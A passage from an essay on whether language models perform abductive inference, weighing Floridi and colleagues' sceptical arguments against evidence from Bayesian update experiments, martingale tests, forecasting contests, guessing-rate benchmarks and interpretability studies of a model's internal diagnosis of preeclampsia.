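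The strongest evidence against making grounding a requirement comes from Floridi and colleagues themselves. They say that a Bayesian network, a program that calculates probabilities for linked causes and effects, effectively performs inference to the best explanation when it finds the likeliest cause of a patient's symptoms. The program has no experience of illness, no understanding of disease and no concept of truth. If it can perform inference to the best explanation, lacking these things can't be what stops a language model from doing so.

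The network does differ from a language model, because someone designed one of its variables to stand for measles and another for a rash, whereas a language model assigns probabilities to tokens. But that difference concerns what the model represents internally, and a sceptic who relies on it has given up the argument from grounding.

The claim that models have no notion of truth could mean that they have no concept of truth, which is hard to test, or that their output does not depend on what is true, which is easier to test. Floridi and colleagues give a good example of the second meaning: a model trained only on astrology would give astrological explanations. It surely would, but a person who had read only astrology might give the same explanations, and we would say that they had reasoned from false beliefs.

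Training also involves more than predicting text. Models are rewarded for answers that pass an automatic check, and Kempt and Lavie point out that this works especially well in mathematics and programming. Floridi and colleagues leave out these rewards when they write that successive GPT models gained nothing extraordinary apart from scale and broader data. In those two fields, at least, the rewards train a model to give answers that are correct as well as plausible. They help much less with a question like Alice's, because no program can check the answer.

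### Proposing without validating

Floridi and colleagues follow Reichenbach in dividing inquiry into two parts: "abduction provides the candidate, and induction assesses it". They say that models seem to do only the first part, which is abduction by their own definition.

So even if models never validate anything, they may still abduce, and they may still be able to compare candidate explanations using the evidence already available. The lack of validation does affect how much anyone should believe the result. Floridi and colleagues are right to advise readers to treat a model's explanation like the opinion of an anonymous forum poster, which may or may not be correct.

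### Learning from other people's explanations

According to Floridi and colleagues, a model would sound like a reasoner even if it were not one, because it has learned the form of explanations from its training text and chat interfaces present its output as a reply from someone who has thought about the question.

The interface may explain why users feel that they are talking to a mechanic, but it can't raise a model's score on a multiple-choice test. Training on human explanations matters far more, but people also learn to reason from explanations. Medical students read worked cases and listen to senior doctors think aloud, and at first they copy the phrases. A child who learns long addition from examples can soon add two numbers that appeared in none of them. We can't tell whether somebody picked up the answers, the phrasing or the method just from knowing that they learned from examples.

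Kempt and Lavie build their reply on this. They hold that reasoning can be purely behavioural, so a system that reaches new results by imitating a person thinking through a problem is reasoning. On their view, understanding is useful but not required. They note that children acquire many ways of reasoning by imitation before they grasp any principle, and that adults go on using rules of thumb they couldn't justify. They therefore want to drop the comparison to a parrot. It may have suited models that only predicted text, but a model that works through a problem step by step gains information from its own output, which a parrot does not.

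This is a functionalist position, which identifies reasoning by what a process does and not by what it is made of. Its weak point is Kempt and Lavie's definition of reasoning as solving problems or producing new information "by virtue of one's own intellectual capacity". The quoted condition is needed to keep the table of symptoms and causes from counting as a reasoner, but to say that a model meets it is to assume that the model has an intellectual capacity of its own, which the sceptic denies.

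The sceptics' best evidence is a pattern of failures. Floridi and colleagues cite models that solve an arithmetic problem in one wording and fail it in another, and models that repeat the standard analogy between an atom and a solar system but fail to follow an unfamiliar one. A system that had learned a template would behave this way, but so do weak students. The failures show that a particular model had not learned a particular method, but they can't show that no model could learn one from text.

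### "At least weak abduction"

In their abstract, Floridi and colleagues say that models produce explanations "without any abductive reasoning". Later they write that models today "seem to perform at least weak abduction", and that the answer about Bob "clearly shows weak abduction" and is even an attempt at strong abduction.

The most charitable reading emphasizes the word "seem". In answer to the objection that models don't infer at all, they say that they are drawing an analogy. They argue that the structure of the output systematically resembles that of an abduction, but they don't claim that a model follows Peirce's method internally. On this reading, the text about Bob has the form of weak abduction, but a different kind of process produced it.

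But they define weak abduction as generating hypotheses without strong commitment. A process does this if it starts from Alice's report and produces two hypotheses because they would explain it. To deny this, they would have to show that the hypotheses appeared for some other reason, or add a requirement such as understanding to the definition. They do neither, and they admit that they have not defined "explanation" rigorously. Their arguments support the claim that models propose explanations without understanding or checking them, but the abstract makes a stronger claim.

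The evidence behind the sceptics' concession is also weaker than it looks. Floridi and colleagues point to a multiple-choice test from *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (2019), in which a model picks the likelier of the explanations it is given. In one example, Jenny comes home to a mess, remembers that she left a window open and suspects a thief. The best model in 2019 scored 68.9%, against 91.4% for people. Floridi and colleagues say that models now often come close to human level, and cite a 2024 paper by Nishant Balepur and colleagues subtitled "How Do LLMs Answer Multiple-Choice Questions Without the Question?". If a model can pick the right option without being given the description of the mess, it is not explaining the mess.

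Before their paper appeared, the philosopher Paul Thagard had reached the opposite verdict. Thagard (2024), in *Can ChatGPT Make Explanatory Inferences?*, defined explanatory inference as creating and evaluating hypotheses that provide explanations, and devised a set of benchmarks for it. He concluded that ChatGPT did both in many domains, although only in words and images, and that claims to the contrary were wrong. This was a change of mind. In a 2021 book he had rated the leading AI systems poorly and expected the gaps to take centuries to fill. "I have never been so wrong so fast," Thagard (2026) writes in *AI Boom or Doom?*

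The models he tested are long out of date, but better scores would not have settled the dispute. Floridi and colleagues cite and accept similar results for GPT-4 on crimes and medical cases, but deny that they show inference. Thagard defines abductive inference as creating and evaluating explanations, while Floridi and colleagues, at least in the abstract, also require something behind the explanations. Thagard can agree that models and people differ in what lies behind their explanations, and he argues in a section of his 2026 book that generative AI is a poor model of human minds.

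### Test scores, causes and reasoning models

Floridi and colleagues address the objection that models sometimes beat people at reasoning tasks, which would be strange if they only generated plausible text. They reply that a model may have met many similar problems in training, or may combine several approaches from its data into one that is stronger than any of them alone. They compare it to a student who has seen so many worked solutions that a new problem in the same format is easy. They also cite a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often accepted fallacious arguments unless told to be critical.

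Those are old models, and test makers have since made it harder to succeed by remembering the answers. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, says that tests with private questions or withheld answers now make up 60% of its main index. This addresses memorised answers, but a model could still do well because it has practised the format, since a private question can look very much like a public one.

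Floridi and colleagues respond to the objection that models have no grasp of causes by saying that people who see smoke infer a real fire, while a model that reads "smoke" predicts the word "fire". They then add that a model asked for a possible cause of smoke will answer "fire", because it has learned the causal relation as a linguistic association. This concedes a lot. If the association distinguishes causes from effects, gives the right answer to new questions and changes with the evidence, it functions as causal knowledge, and the remaining objection is only about where that knowledge came from.

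Reasoning models, which write a long trace before answering, are the hardest case for their view. They reply that GPT-5.1 is still a token-completion model, that its hidden trace is more text of the same kind, and that the model is in effect prompting itself to think step by step. They attribute the benefit of such prompts to the training data, in which step-by-step reasoning tends to accompany correct solutions.

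Some results conflict with that explanation. Højer cites work in which nonsensical traces still improved the answers on certain tasks, and Kempt and Lavie cite an experiment in which meaningless filler tokens replaced the written reasoning without loss. Human authors don't reach correct solutions by writing meaningless filler, so imitation of their habits can't be why the filler helps. The same results are a problem for Kempt and Lavie. They think that models reason *by* imitating people who think out loud, but here the models did as well without the imitation. Both sides judge a trace by how it reads in English. *State over Tokens* (2025) avoids the problem by judging the tokens only by what they do for the computation.

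### What could count against the thesis

When a model does well, Floridi and colleagues can say that the pattern was in its training data. When it fails, they can say that it only appeared to reason. If its explanations became indistinguishable from human ones, they could say that the imitation had improved. They say that adding a component that performs abduction would only confirm that the model needed one. Each reply is reasonable by itself, but together they leave it unclear what a model could do that would count as abduction.

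Daniel Stoljar and Vincent Zhang make a stronger claim than some other sceptics. Their argument, which Stone summarises in *Why ChatGPT Doesn’t Think*, starts from the premise that genuine thinking requires rational responses to evidence. People can check whether a system responds this way, so this form of scepticism could turn out to be false.

Højer suggests a way to measure part of it. If two texts are logically equivalent, a model should treat them alike, and the total variation distance shows how far it falls short. For two probability distributions p and q over the same hypotheses, this is

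V(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(h) − q(h)|,

which is 0 when they agree completely and 1 when they have nothing in common. Højer applies it to next tokens, but it works for explanations too. Suppose that a model, asked many times about Bob, picks slipping 70% of the time and fainting 30%. When the user calls him Robert and writes "spilled" for "spilt", the figures are 66% and 34%. The distance is 0.04, so the wording hardly matters. Then Alice mentions the diabetes, the missed breakfast and the dry soles, and the figures change to 20% and 80%. The distance from the original answer is 0.5, in the right direction.

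A model that abduces should show small distances when only the wording changes and large ones when the evidence changes. A model that copies familiar stories should often show the reverse. The test shouldn't require perfection, since Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people's choices also change with the wording of a problem. Højer's other measure is whether a model gives nearly all its probability to a conclusion that follows by a rule of logic. That suits deduction but not abduction, because several explanations may each deserve some of the probability.

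Floridi and colleagues could still say that the training data contained the right pattern of changes. Højer plans experiments that would limit this reply. He will train small models on artificial text whose logical structure he controls, so he will know what the training data contained. If such a model explained a new combination of facts correctly, and its internal workings showed that it had combined them, it would be very hard to maintain that there is no abduction at all.

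### Over-abduction and the guessing rate

Floridi and colleagues make one claim that is much easier to test, which is that a model always chooses an explanation, even when none is justified, because it cannot "resist" explaining. Where a person might say they need more information, the model guesses, and if nothing in its training fits, it may invent a syndrome or a body part. They call this over-abduction and trace it to training data in which an AI rarely says "I don't know", and to developers and users who prefer answers that sound certain.

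Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual knowledge that measures something close to this. The firm takes all the questions that a model did not answer correctly and calculates

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

Artificial Analysis calls this the hallucination rate. A model that never declines to answer would score near 100%. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 4%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

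So over-abduction is a common fault in models, but it does not define what they can and cannot do. Argon writes its answers token by token like the others, yet it usually declines to answer when it lacks the answer. The rate has also fallen a long way within one family of models. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro* reports 88% for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, and Argon had 15% before Artificial Analysis revised the questions in October 2026. Argon's 4% comes from the revised questions, so it is not directly comparable with the 88%.

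Holding back also means giving fewer correct answers. On the questions used before the revision, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports 50% correct answers for Argon and 63% for GPT-6 Astra, with guessing rates of 15% and 51%. Out of every 1,000 questions, Argon got 500 right and about 75 wrong, while GPT-6 Astra got 630 right and about 189 wrong. The firm's overall score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was almost the same for both. The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A doctor would probably want Argon, while someone looking for ideas to check might prefer GPT-6 Astra.

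Argon doesn't say "I don't know" at random, even if, as a sceptic could object, this is just another phrase that a model has learned to produce. On the revised questions it got about 48% right and 2% wrong, so when it gave a full answer it was right about 96% of the time. If it had been declining questions at random, it would have to be able to answer about 96% of all the questions correctly, and the best model on the test scores 68%. Something in Argon separates the questions it can answer from those it can't. That is difficult to reconcile with the claim that a model has no awareness of its own ignorance, at least if awareness means only this ability.

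Incentives probably explain much of the guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025) notes that most tests reward right answers without penalising wrong ones, which encourages developers to build models that attempt every question. Floridi and colleagues list the ability to say "I do not know" among the things people should add from outside the model, along with search engines and human oversight. But if Google achieved Argon's low rate through training, that ability is part of the same probabilities that produce the explanations.

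The test has an important limit as evidence about abduction, because it asks for facts. A model might decline to guess a date but still always offer an explanation for Bob's fall. The guessing rate also counts every wrong answer as a guess, even when the model had learned something false. A closer test of over-abduction would give models Alice's sentence, ask what happened to Bob, and accept only the answer that the sentence doesn't settle it.

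## Weighing hypotheses by probability

The argument that models only generate plausible text also has a statistical version. Floridi and colleagues write that models "perform prior predictive sampling but lack an external feedback loop for posterior evaluation". These terms come from Bayesian statistics, which assigns each hypothesis a probability and uses Bayes' theorem to update it when evidence arrives.

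Their standard example of abduction is a wet lawn. Someone comes home, finds the lawn wet and guesses that it rained, although a sprinkler would also explain it. To put invented numbers on this, suppose that the probability of rain on a given day is 0.3, the probability that someone ran the sprinkler is 0.1, and the probability of neither is 0.6 (ignoring days with both). These are the priors. The likelihoods are the probabilities of a wet lawn under each hypothesis, say 0.9 after rain, 0.9 after the sprinkler and 0.02 otherwise, for dew or a burst pipe. Bayes's theorem combines them into a posterior, the probability of the hypothesis h given the evidence e:

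p(h | e) = p(e | h) p(h) / p(e)

The numerator is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for rain, 0.09 for the sprinkler and 0.012 for neither. These add up to p(e) = 0.372, and dividing each by p(e) gives posteriors of about 0.73, 0.24 and 0.03. Rain and the sprinkler explain the wet lawn equally well, so rain ranks above the sprinkler only because it is more common.

Then the homeowner looks over the fence and finds the neighbour's lawn dry. Rain would almost certainly have wetted both lawns, so the probability of a dry lawn next door is 0.05 if it rained and 0.95 if it didn't. If the states of the two lawns are independent given the cause, the old posteriors can serve as the new priors, and the same calculation now makes the sprinkler the most probable cause.

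| | Rain | Sprinkler | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Likelihood of the wet lawn | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Posterior after the wet lawn | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Likelihood of the dry lawn next door | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Posterior after both | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.10 |

### What "prior predictive sampling" would mean

A prior predictive distribution gives the probability of an observation before any evidence has come in, by averaging over the hypotheses:

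p(e) = Σ p(e | h) p(h)

To sample from it, a program draws a hypothesis according to the priors and then an observation according to that hypothesis. In 1,000 runs, it would draw rain about 300 times, with a wet lawn in 270 of them. It would draw the sprinkler 100 times, with 90 wet lawns, and neither 600 times, with 12 wet lawns. The lawn would be dry in the other 628 runs.

A posterior predictive distribution does the same for a new observation e′, but weights the hypotheses by their posteriors:

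p(e′ | e) = Σ p(e′ | h) p(h | e)

In the 1,000 runs, this means discarding the 628 with a dry lawn and keeping the other 372. The neighbour's lawn is dry in about 110 of those, or 30%. Before anyone had seen the wet lawn, the figure was 68%.

The two kinds of sampling give different answers, and a language model's are of the second kind. If a user writes that the lawn is wet and asks why, the model draws its reply from a distribution conditional on those words. A prior predictive sampler would ignore them and usually describe a dry lawn. Floridi and colleagues largely grant this one sentence earlier, when they describe models as aiming at "the conditional distribution of tokens in text".

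The claim holds exactly for evidence that nobody has given the model. "Prior" and "posterior" are relative to a piece of evidence, so the 0.73 for rain is the posterior after observing one lawn and the prior before observing the neighbour's. A model on its own can't check the neighbour's lawn, but once the user types that it is dry, or a search tool adds that fact to the text, the model conditions its samples on that too. The update lasts only for that conversation, because the model's parameters stay the same.

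A model can sample conditionally on the evidence and still weigh it incorrectly. It might assign too high a probability to burst pipes because people write about them more than about dew. It could also respond to the evidence but give it too little weight.

*Embers of autoregression* uses Bayes's theorem to predict an error of this kind. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises p(input | output) × p(output), so common outputs have an advantage. This shouldn't matter in a task with only one right answer, such as decoding a message in which each letter has moved thirteen places along the alphabet, because the likelihood, p(input | output), is zero for every wrong decoding. But a model only estimates likelihoods, and if its estimates are slightly off, it can choose a common phrase over the correct one.

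Suppose a model in the lawn example treats the dry lawn next door as weak evidence, using likelihoods of 0.3 for rain and 0.7 for the sprinkler instead of 0.05 and 0.95. It then gives rain a probability of 0.53 and the sprinkler 0.41. The probabilities have moved in the right direction, but rain, the wrong cause, still ranks first.

### In-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference

There is a theoretical reason to expect that predicting text teaches a model to condition well. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) try to explain why a model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. For example, given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish" as the next word.

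Their explanation is that documents have hidden themes, which they call concepts. A short biography tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model that predicts such text well has to work out from the opening words what kind of document it is in. The same skill then works on a prompt:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt)

This is a posterior predictive distribution, with concepts in place of rain and sprinklers. Xie and colleagues write it as an integral because there may be a continuous range of concepts. If every example is twice as probable under the right concept as under a rival, ten examples multiply the odds in the right concept's favour by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. Xie and colleagues prove that with enough examples the prediction becomes the best possible one, provided that the right concept is sufficiently distinct from the others.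 The concept must be distinct because prompts contain jumps that are unusual in ordinary documents, such as from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" in a list of biographical facts, and the evidence in each example must outweigh the confusion these jumps cause.

To test the idea, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on 1,000 artificial documents, about 10 million tokens in all, generated from five concepts. With 64 examples in the prompt and a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a four-layer transformer (the type of network behind today's models) was right 60% of the time, and a 16-layer one was right 85% of the time. Networks trained on text with only one concept didn't show this ability, and neither did networks trained on text that contained every possible transition between tokens but no concepts. So the networks needed training text with something hidden to infer, and variety alone wasn't enough.

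Two other results are less favorable. The networks failed on prompts built from concepts absent from training, much as Bayes's theorem can never raise a prior of zero. And when the researchers tried all 24 orders of four examples, accuracy varied by 10 to 40% between orders, whereas the homeowner's final probabilities don't depend on which lawn she looks at first.

### The martingale tests

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested real models for another property that Bayesian reasoning must have. The lawn again gives a simple case. After the first observation, rain has a probability of 0.726. If the neighbour's lawn turns out to be wet, that will rise to 0.981, and if it is dry, it will fall to 0.122. The homeowner expects these outcomes with probabilities 0.703 and 0.297, and

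0.703 × 0.981 + 0.297 × 0.122 ≈ 0.726.

Her expected probability after looking equals her probability now. If it didn't, she could change her mind just by imagining what she might see. A sequence of probabilities with this property is called a martingale.

Falck and colleagues apply this to sequences such as coin tosses. Given n tosses Z₁, …, Zₙ, a model should satisfy

p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

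for every k. In other words, its probability of heads on the next toss should equal its probability of heads k tosses ahead, averaged over everything it might generate in between. They give the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a model to fill in the rest, to decide whether to stop early. If the property fails, the prediction for a patient can depend on the order in which the model fills in the others, although the order means nothing.

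They tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4, comparing each with a Bayesian program on data whose true source they knew. In one experiment, the models received the results of 50 tosses of a coin that landed heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, then continued the sequence. For 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of the Bayesian program, with GPT-4 the main exception. When the models continued for 100 tosses, deviations were more frequent. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly. In a third experiment, the data were sentences about whether patients had a symptom and a disease, and the two models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both deviated.

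We should expect some drift from any approximation. If a model has a 1% chance of deviating at each toss, the chance that it has deviated at least once is 22% after 25 tosses and 63% after 100. Falck and colleagues allowed for this by keeping most of the sequences short and discarding outliers, and still concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They also found that GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen little data. The 170-billion-parameter GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They think this may be because the later models had received instruction training.

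How much this damages Xie and colleagues' theory depends on what the model is inferring. They describe it as inferring what kind of document it is reading, and order matters in a document, unlike in a series of coin tosses. A person who types out a hundred "random" tosses will probably get bored and change the pattern, and a model that expected this would fail the martingale test while predicting human text very well. The theory survives on that reading, but it is less reassuring for the drug company, which is concerned with patients rather than documents. *Everything Is Prediction*, a review of machine learning as Bayesian inference, also concludes that real models pass these tests only partially.

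### Teaching a model to update

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a task closer to a language model's ordinary work than coin tosses. A model acts as a booking assistant for a simulated traveller, who has fixed but unstated preferences about departure time, duration, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the traveller wanted. There are 624 possible travellers, few enough for a program to apply Bayes's theorem exactly. After every round, the researchers tested each assistant on 100 new sets of flights, where guessing would be right a third of the time.

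The Bayesian program went from 58% correct after one round to 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, stayed at 37%, while GPT-4.1 Mini went from 40% to 42% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45% to 51%. The best of the eight models, Llama 3 70B, reached 58%. Human volunteers went from 39% to 47%. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor giving them 30 rounds made a meaningful difference. Salimi and colleagues likewise find that models rarely revise a first hypothesis when evidence arrives gradually.

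With real people in the traveller's role, the untrained models did well from the first round and then failed to improve. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to people's predictability, since most of them prefer cheap flights. The models had a good prior and hardly updated it, a problem that would not have been apparent in a test with typical users. "Prior predictive sampling" fairly describes how the models behaved here, though it is wrong as a description of how they produce text.

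The researchers then trained three of the small models further, in two ways. Some copied an "oracle" that always recommended the right flight. Others copied the Bayesian program, including its many wrong guesses in early rounds. Copying the program worked better:

| Correct after five rounds | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37% | 38% | 37% |
| Trained on the right answers | 61% | 62% | 53% |
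| Trained on the Bayesian program | 76% | 75% | 68% |

A model learns more from the Bayesian program's guesses, even though some are wrong, than from the oracle's right answers, because the guesses reflect what the evidence supports so far. In round one, the evidence doesn't yet determine the right answer, so a model that copies the oracle learns to be certain without grounds. The skill also carried over to tasks outside the training. Gemma's score rose from 37% to 66% at recommending hotels, and from 54% to 73% in a simulated web shop with real products, for which nobody had built a Bayesian program to copy.

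This training only involved predicting the next token of the program's recommendations, so next-token prediction doesn't prevent a model from learning to update. But the hypotheses were given in advance, as combinations of preferences over four listed features, and the models only had to weigh them.

A model might learn to copy a Bayesian program's answers without reasoning like a Bayesian. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the trained versions of Gemma. The version trained on the program's answers agreed with the program's recommendations 84% of the time, against 69% for the version trained on correct answers. Shuffling the order of the evidence made no significant difference to either. When the version trained on the program's answers disagreed with the program, it tended to pick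 the program's second choice, as a slightly inaccurate Bayesian would.

The researchers could also recover something close to the program's beliefs about the traveller from the model's internal activity. They then altered that activity to insert a different belief, such as that the traveller wants a low price, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same otherwise. The model trained on the Bayesian program scored 0.77 on this measure, while the other model scored 0.52, close to chance. Replacing the first model's last step with an exact calculation from its own beliefs raised its agreement by only two percentage points, so most of its remaining errors seem to come from the beliefs. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the model is still "not a genuine Bayesian decision maker", because it only partly uses its beliefs.

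In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), the model again copies a Bayesian teacher, but it learns to write down its beliefs before it acts. In a word-guessing game, it writes out the last feedback letter by letter, gives a verdict on each remaining candidate and lists the survivors. The teacher also chooses its guesses by how much information it expects from the answer, whereas Qiu and colleagues' assistant could not choose what evidence it received in the next round.

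### Forecasting as a practical test

Those experiments used small models and well-defined problems, but forecasting makes similar demands on the strongest systems. The answer to a question about next month can't be in the training data, so a forecaster has to start from how often such events happen and adjust for the news. The forecast is a posterior predictive probability, like the homeowner's 30% for a dry lawn next door.

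Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that forecasters have to be compared with one another, because the share of correct answers depends on how hard the questions are. The forecasting site Metaculus runs regular contests between professional forecasters and bots, which are language models with instructions, search tools and code around them. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

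Four of the ten professionals, scored individually, still beat every bot, but professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

Pooling forecasts helps if the forecasters are good. The ten best bots together nearly matched the professionals, but all 274 bots together trailed the professionals by 12 points. The benefit of combining forecasts within a single bot is less clear. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winning bots combine several forecasts, and that winners used about 1.7 research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for the rest. It also reports that letting a bot search repeatedly and decide what to look up next tends to work better than a single search.

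*What AI forecasting strategy works best*, a survey of bot makers after the spring 2026 contest, tested 33 features across about 40 bots and found no statistically significant correlation with score after correction. Bots that scraped web pages tended to score better (a correlation of +0.33), as did those that used more sources (+0.19), while those that combined several forecasts did slightly worse (−0.19). Having a model criticise its own forecasts had almost no correlation with score (−0.07). These figures also can't separate the effect of a technique from differences between the people who choose it. Measuring what search contributes would require running the same bot on the same questions with and without search.

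Search also brings in other people's conclusions. Bots that checked similar questions or prediction markets tended to do better (+0.34, again not significant after correction). The same issue affects ForecastBench, a rival comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI has probably caught up with the best human forecasters there. *The copier line* reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it, so a program that copied the price would have outscored most of them without weighing any evidence.

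Even so, the Metaculus result is hard to reconcile with the idea that these systems only repeat familiar stories. A bot that ignored the news, or gave it the wrong weight, would not match professionals over a whole season. The result reflects the whole bot, since the search tools supply the evidence and the model does most of the weighing. A good forecast also doesn't require a good explanation. Someone who had learned that the neighbour's lawn is usually dry when this one is wet could correctly predict a dry lawn next door without considering that a sprinkler had wet this one.

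### Does explaining reduce to Bayes's theorem?

Philosophers disagree about whether a system that weighed evidence perfectly would be inferring the best explanation. Floridi and colleagues count Lipton among those who treat inference to the best explanation as a qualitative version of Bayesian reasoning. On this view, picking the best explanation means judging which hypothesis has the highest posterior probability. Igor Douven holds that explanatory inference departs from Bayes's theorem and may be superior to it.

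Lipton's distinction between lovely and likely explanations suggests how the reduction could work. Nobody measured the probabilities in the lawn example. The 0.05 for a dry lawn next door after rain comes from thinking about how rain would explain a wet lawn. Rain falls over a wide area, so it should have wetted both lawns. On this view, people without a table of probabilities arrive at the likelihoods, and often the priors too, by thinking about explanations. They can then use Bayes's theorem to combine these numbers.

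Douven's reasoner gives the best explanation a bonus that is in neither the prior nor the likelihood. One way to write such a rule is

p_new(h) = [p(e | h) p(h) + b(h)] / Σ [p(e | h′) p(h′) + b(h′)],

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses h′ and b is positive for the best explanation and zero for the others. The sprinkler is clearly the best explanation of one wet lawn beside a dry one. With a bonus of 0.05 at that step, its probability rises to 0.81, where Bayes's theorem gives 0.77.

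An obvious objection is that no evidence supports the extra 0.04. Suppose the homeowner follows this rule and would give the bonus to rain if both lawns were wet. Before she looks over the fence, she gives the sprinkler a probability of 0.24, but she can calculate that her probability after looking will average 0.25. Van Fraassen, who raised the objection about the best of a bad lot, argued that a bookmaker who knew her rule could use this discrepancy to sell her a set of bets that was certain to lose her money. In reply, defenders of the bonus can point to simulations by Douven and Sylvia Wenmackers, which Floridi and colleagues call compelling, in which inference to the best explanation outperformed Bayes's theorem in a social setting. The benefit of reaching the truth sooner may outweigh the risk of losing to a hypothetical bookmaker.

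The homeowner's rule also violates the martingale property. So a model's failure on Falck and colleagues' tests shows that it isn't Bayesian, but it could still be making explanatory inferences of Douven's kind. If it were, its errors would have to favour good explanations, and a drift that grows with the number of coin tosses doesn't appear to do so.

The choice between the two rules matters fairly little for judging models. In the lawn example, they differ by four percentage points and both rank the sprinkler first. On the flight task, the untrained Gemma model fell 44 points short of the Bayesian program because it barely responded to the traveller's choices. No plausible bonus for good explanations would justify so weak a response.

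## Association or inference inside the model

A homeowner sees that her lawn is wet and predicts that the lawn next door is dry. She might predict this because the lawn next door is usually dry when hers is wet, or because she suspects that her sprinkler wet her lawn. Only the second reason explains why her lawn is wet, so only a prediction based on it should change if she learns that the sprinkler broke last week.

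Researchers can try something similar on a language model, because they can read its internal activity and alter it. Three findings would favour inference over the recall of a stock explanation:

1. Between the evidence and the answer, the model represents a hypothesis that the prompt doesn't state.
2. The answer depends on this representation, so altering it changes the answer in the way a different hypothesis would.
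3. The model succeeds even when its training text never paired this evidence with this explanation.

None of these is enough on its own. A model might represent a hypothesis but not use it. It might use the hypothesis but have memorised both steps, from symptoms to disease and from disease to further symptoms. It might also get an unfamiliar case right only because it resembles a familiar one.

### A diagnosis the model didn't write

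Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In one test, they described a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked the model which other symptom a doctor should ask about if the doctor could ask about only one. The model's most likely answer was visual disturbances, followed by protein in the urine.

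Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentions. The model could have reached them through a direct link from words to words, since medical texts that mention pregnancy, headache and high blood pressure often mention disturbed vision too. Or it could have arrived at preeclampsia first and then at its other symptoms. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) point out in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that the direct route requires no understanding of what the doctor is diagnosing.

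It is hard to tell which route a model takes by looking at its neurons, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons with 30 million substitute units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to one recognisable idea. The researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. One feature active for this patient responds most strongly to the word "preeclampsia".

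Next they calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones, drop the weak connections, and group features with similar meanings by hand. This produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the probable steps from prompt to answer. In this patient's graph, the pregnancy features contributed most to activating the preeclampsia features, followed by the blood pressure features. The preeclampsia features then activated features for other symptoms of preeclampsia, including the two in the model's answers. Features for a rival diagnosis, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, were also active.

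The graph describes an imitation of the model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it on the model itself. They reran the prompt while holding the preeclampsia features at a negative multiple of their original value. The features for other symptoms of preeclampsia switched off, and the model's top answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease.

This is good evidence on the first two criteria. The model represented a diagnosis that nobody had given it and relied on it to choose the next question, which is roughly what accepting a hypothesis requires in strong abduction. The switch to appetite is harder to interpret. The rival diagnosis may have taken over, or abdominal pain and nausea may have a direct link to appetite that became visible only once the stronger route was gone. Suppressing the gallbladder features as well would help to separate these possibilities.

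Lindsey and colleagues ran a better test on a simpler example. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin", and its graph runs through features for Texas. When the researchers suppressed those features and activated the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Suppressing a feature can show that it matters, but swapping it for another also shows what it represents, because the researchers can predict the new answer. An equivalent test for the pregnant patient would replace the preeclampsia features with those for another disease and check whether the model asks about that disease's symptoms.

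The Dallas graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used the two-step route and this shortcut together. Lindsey and colleagues report finding such parallel routes in almost every prompt they examine.

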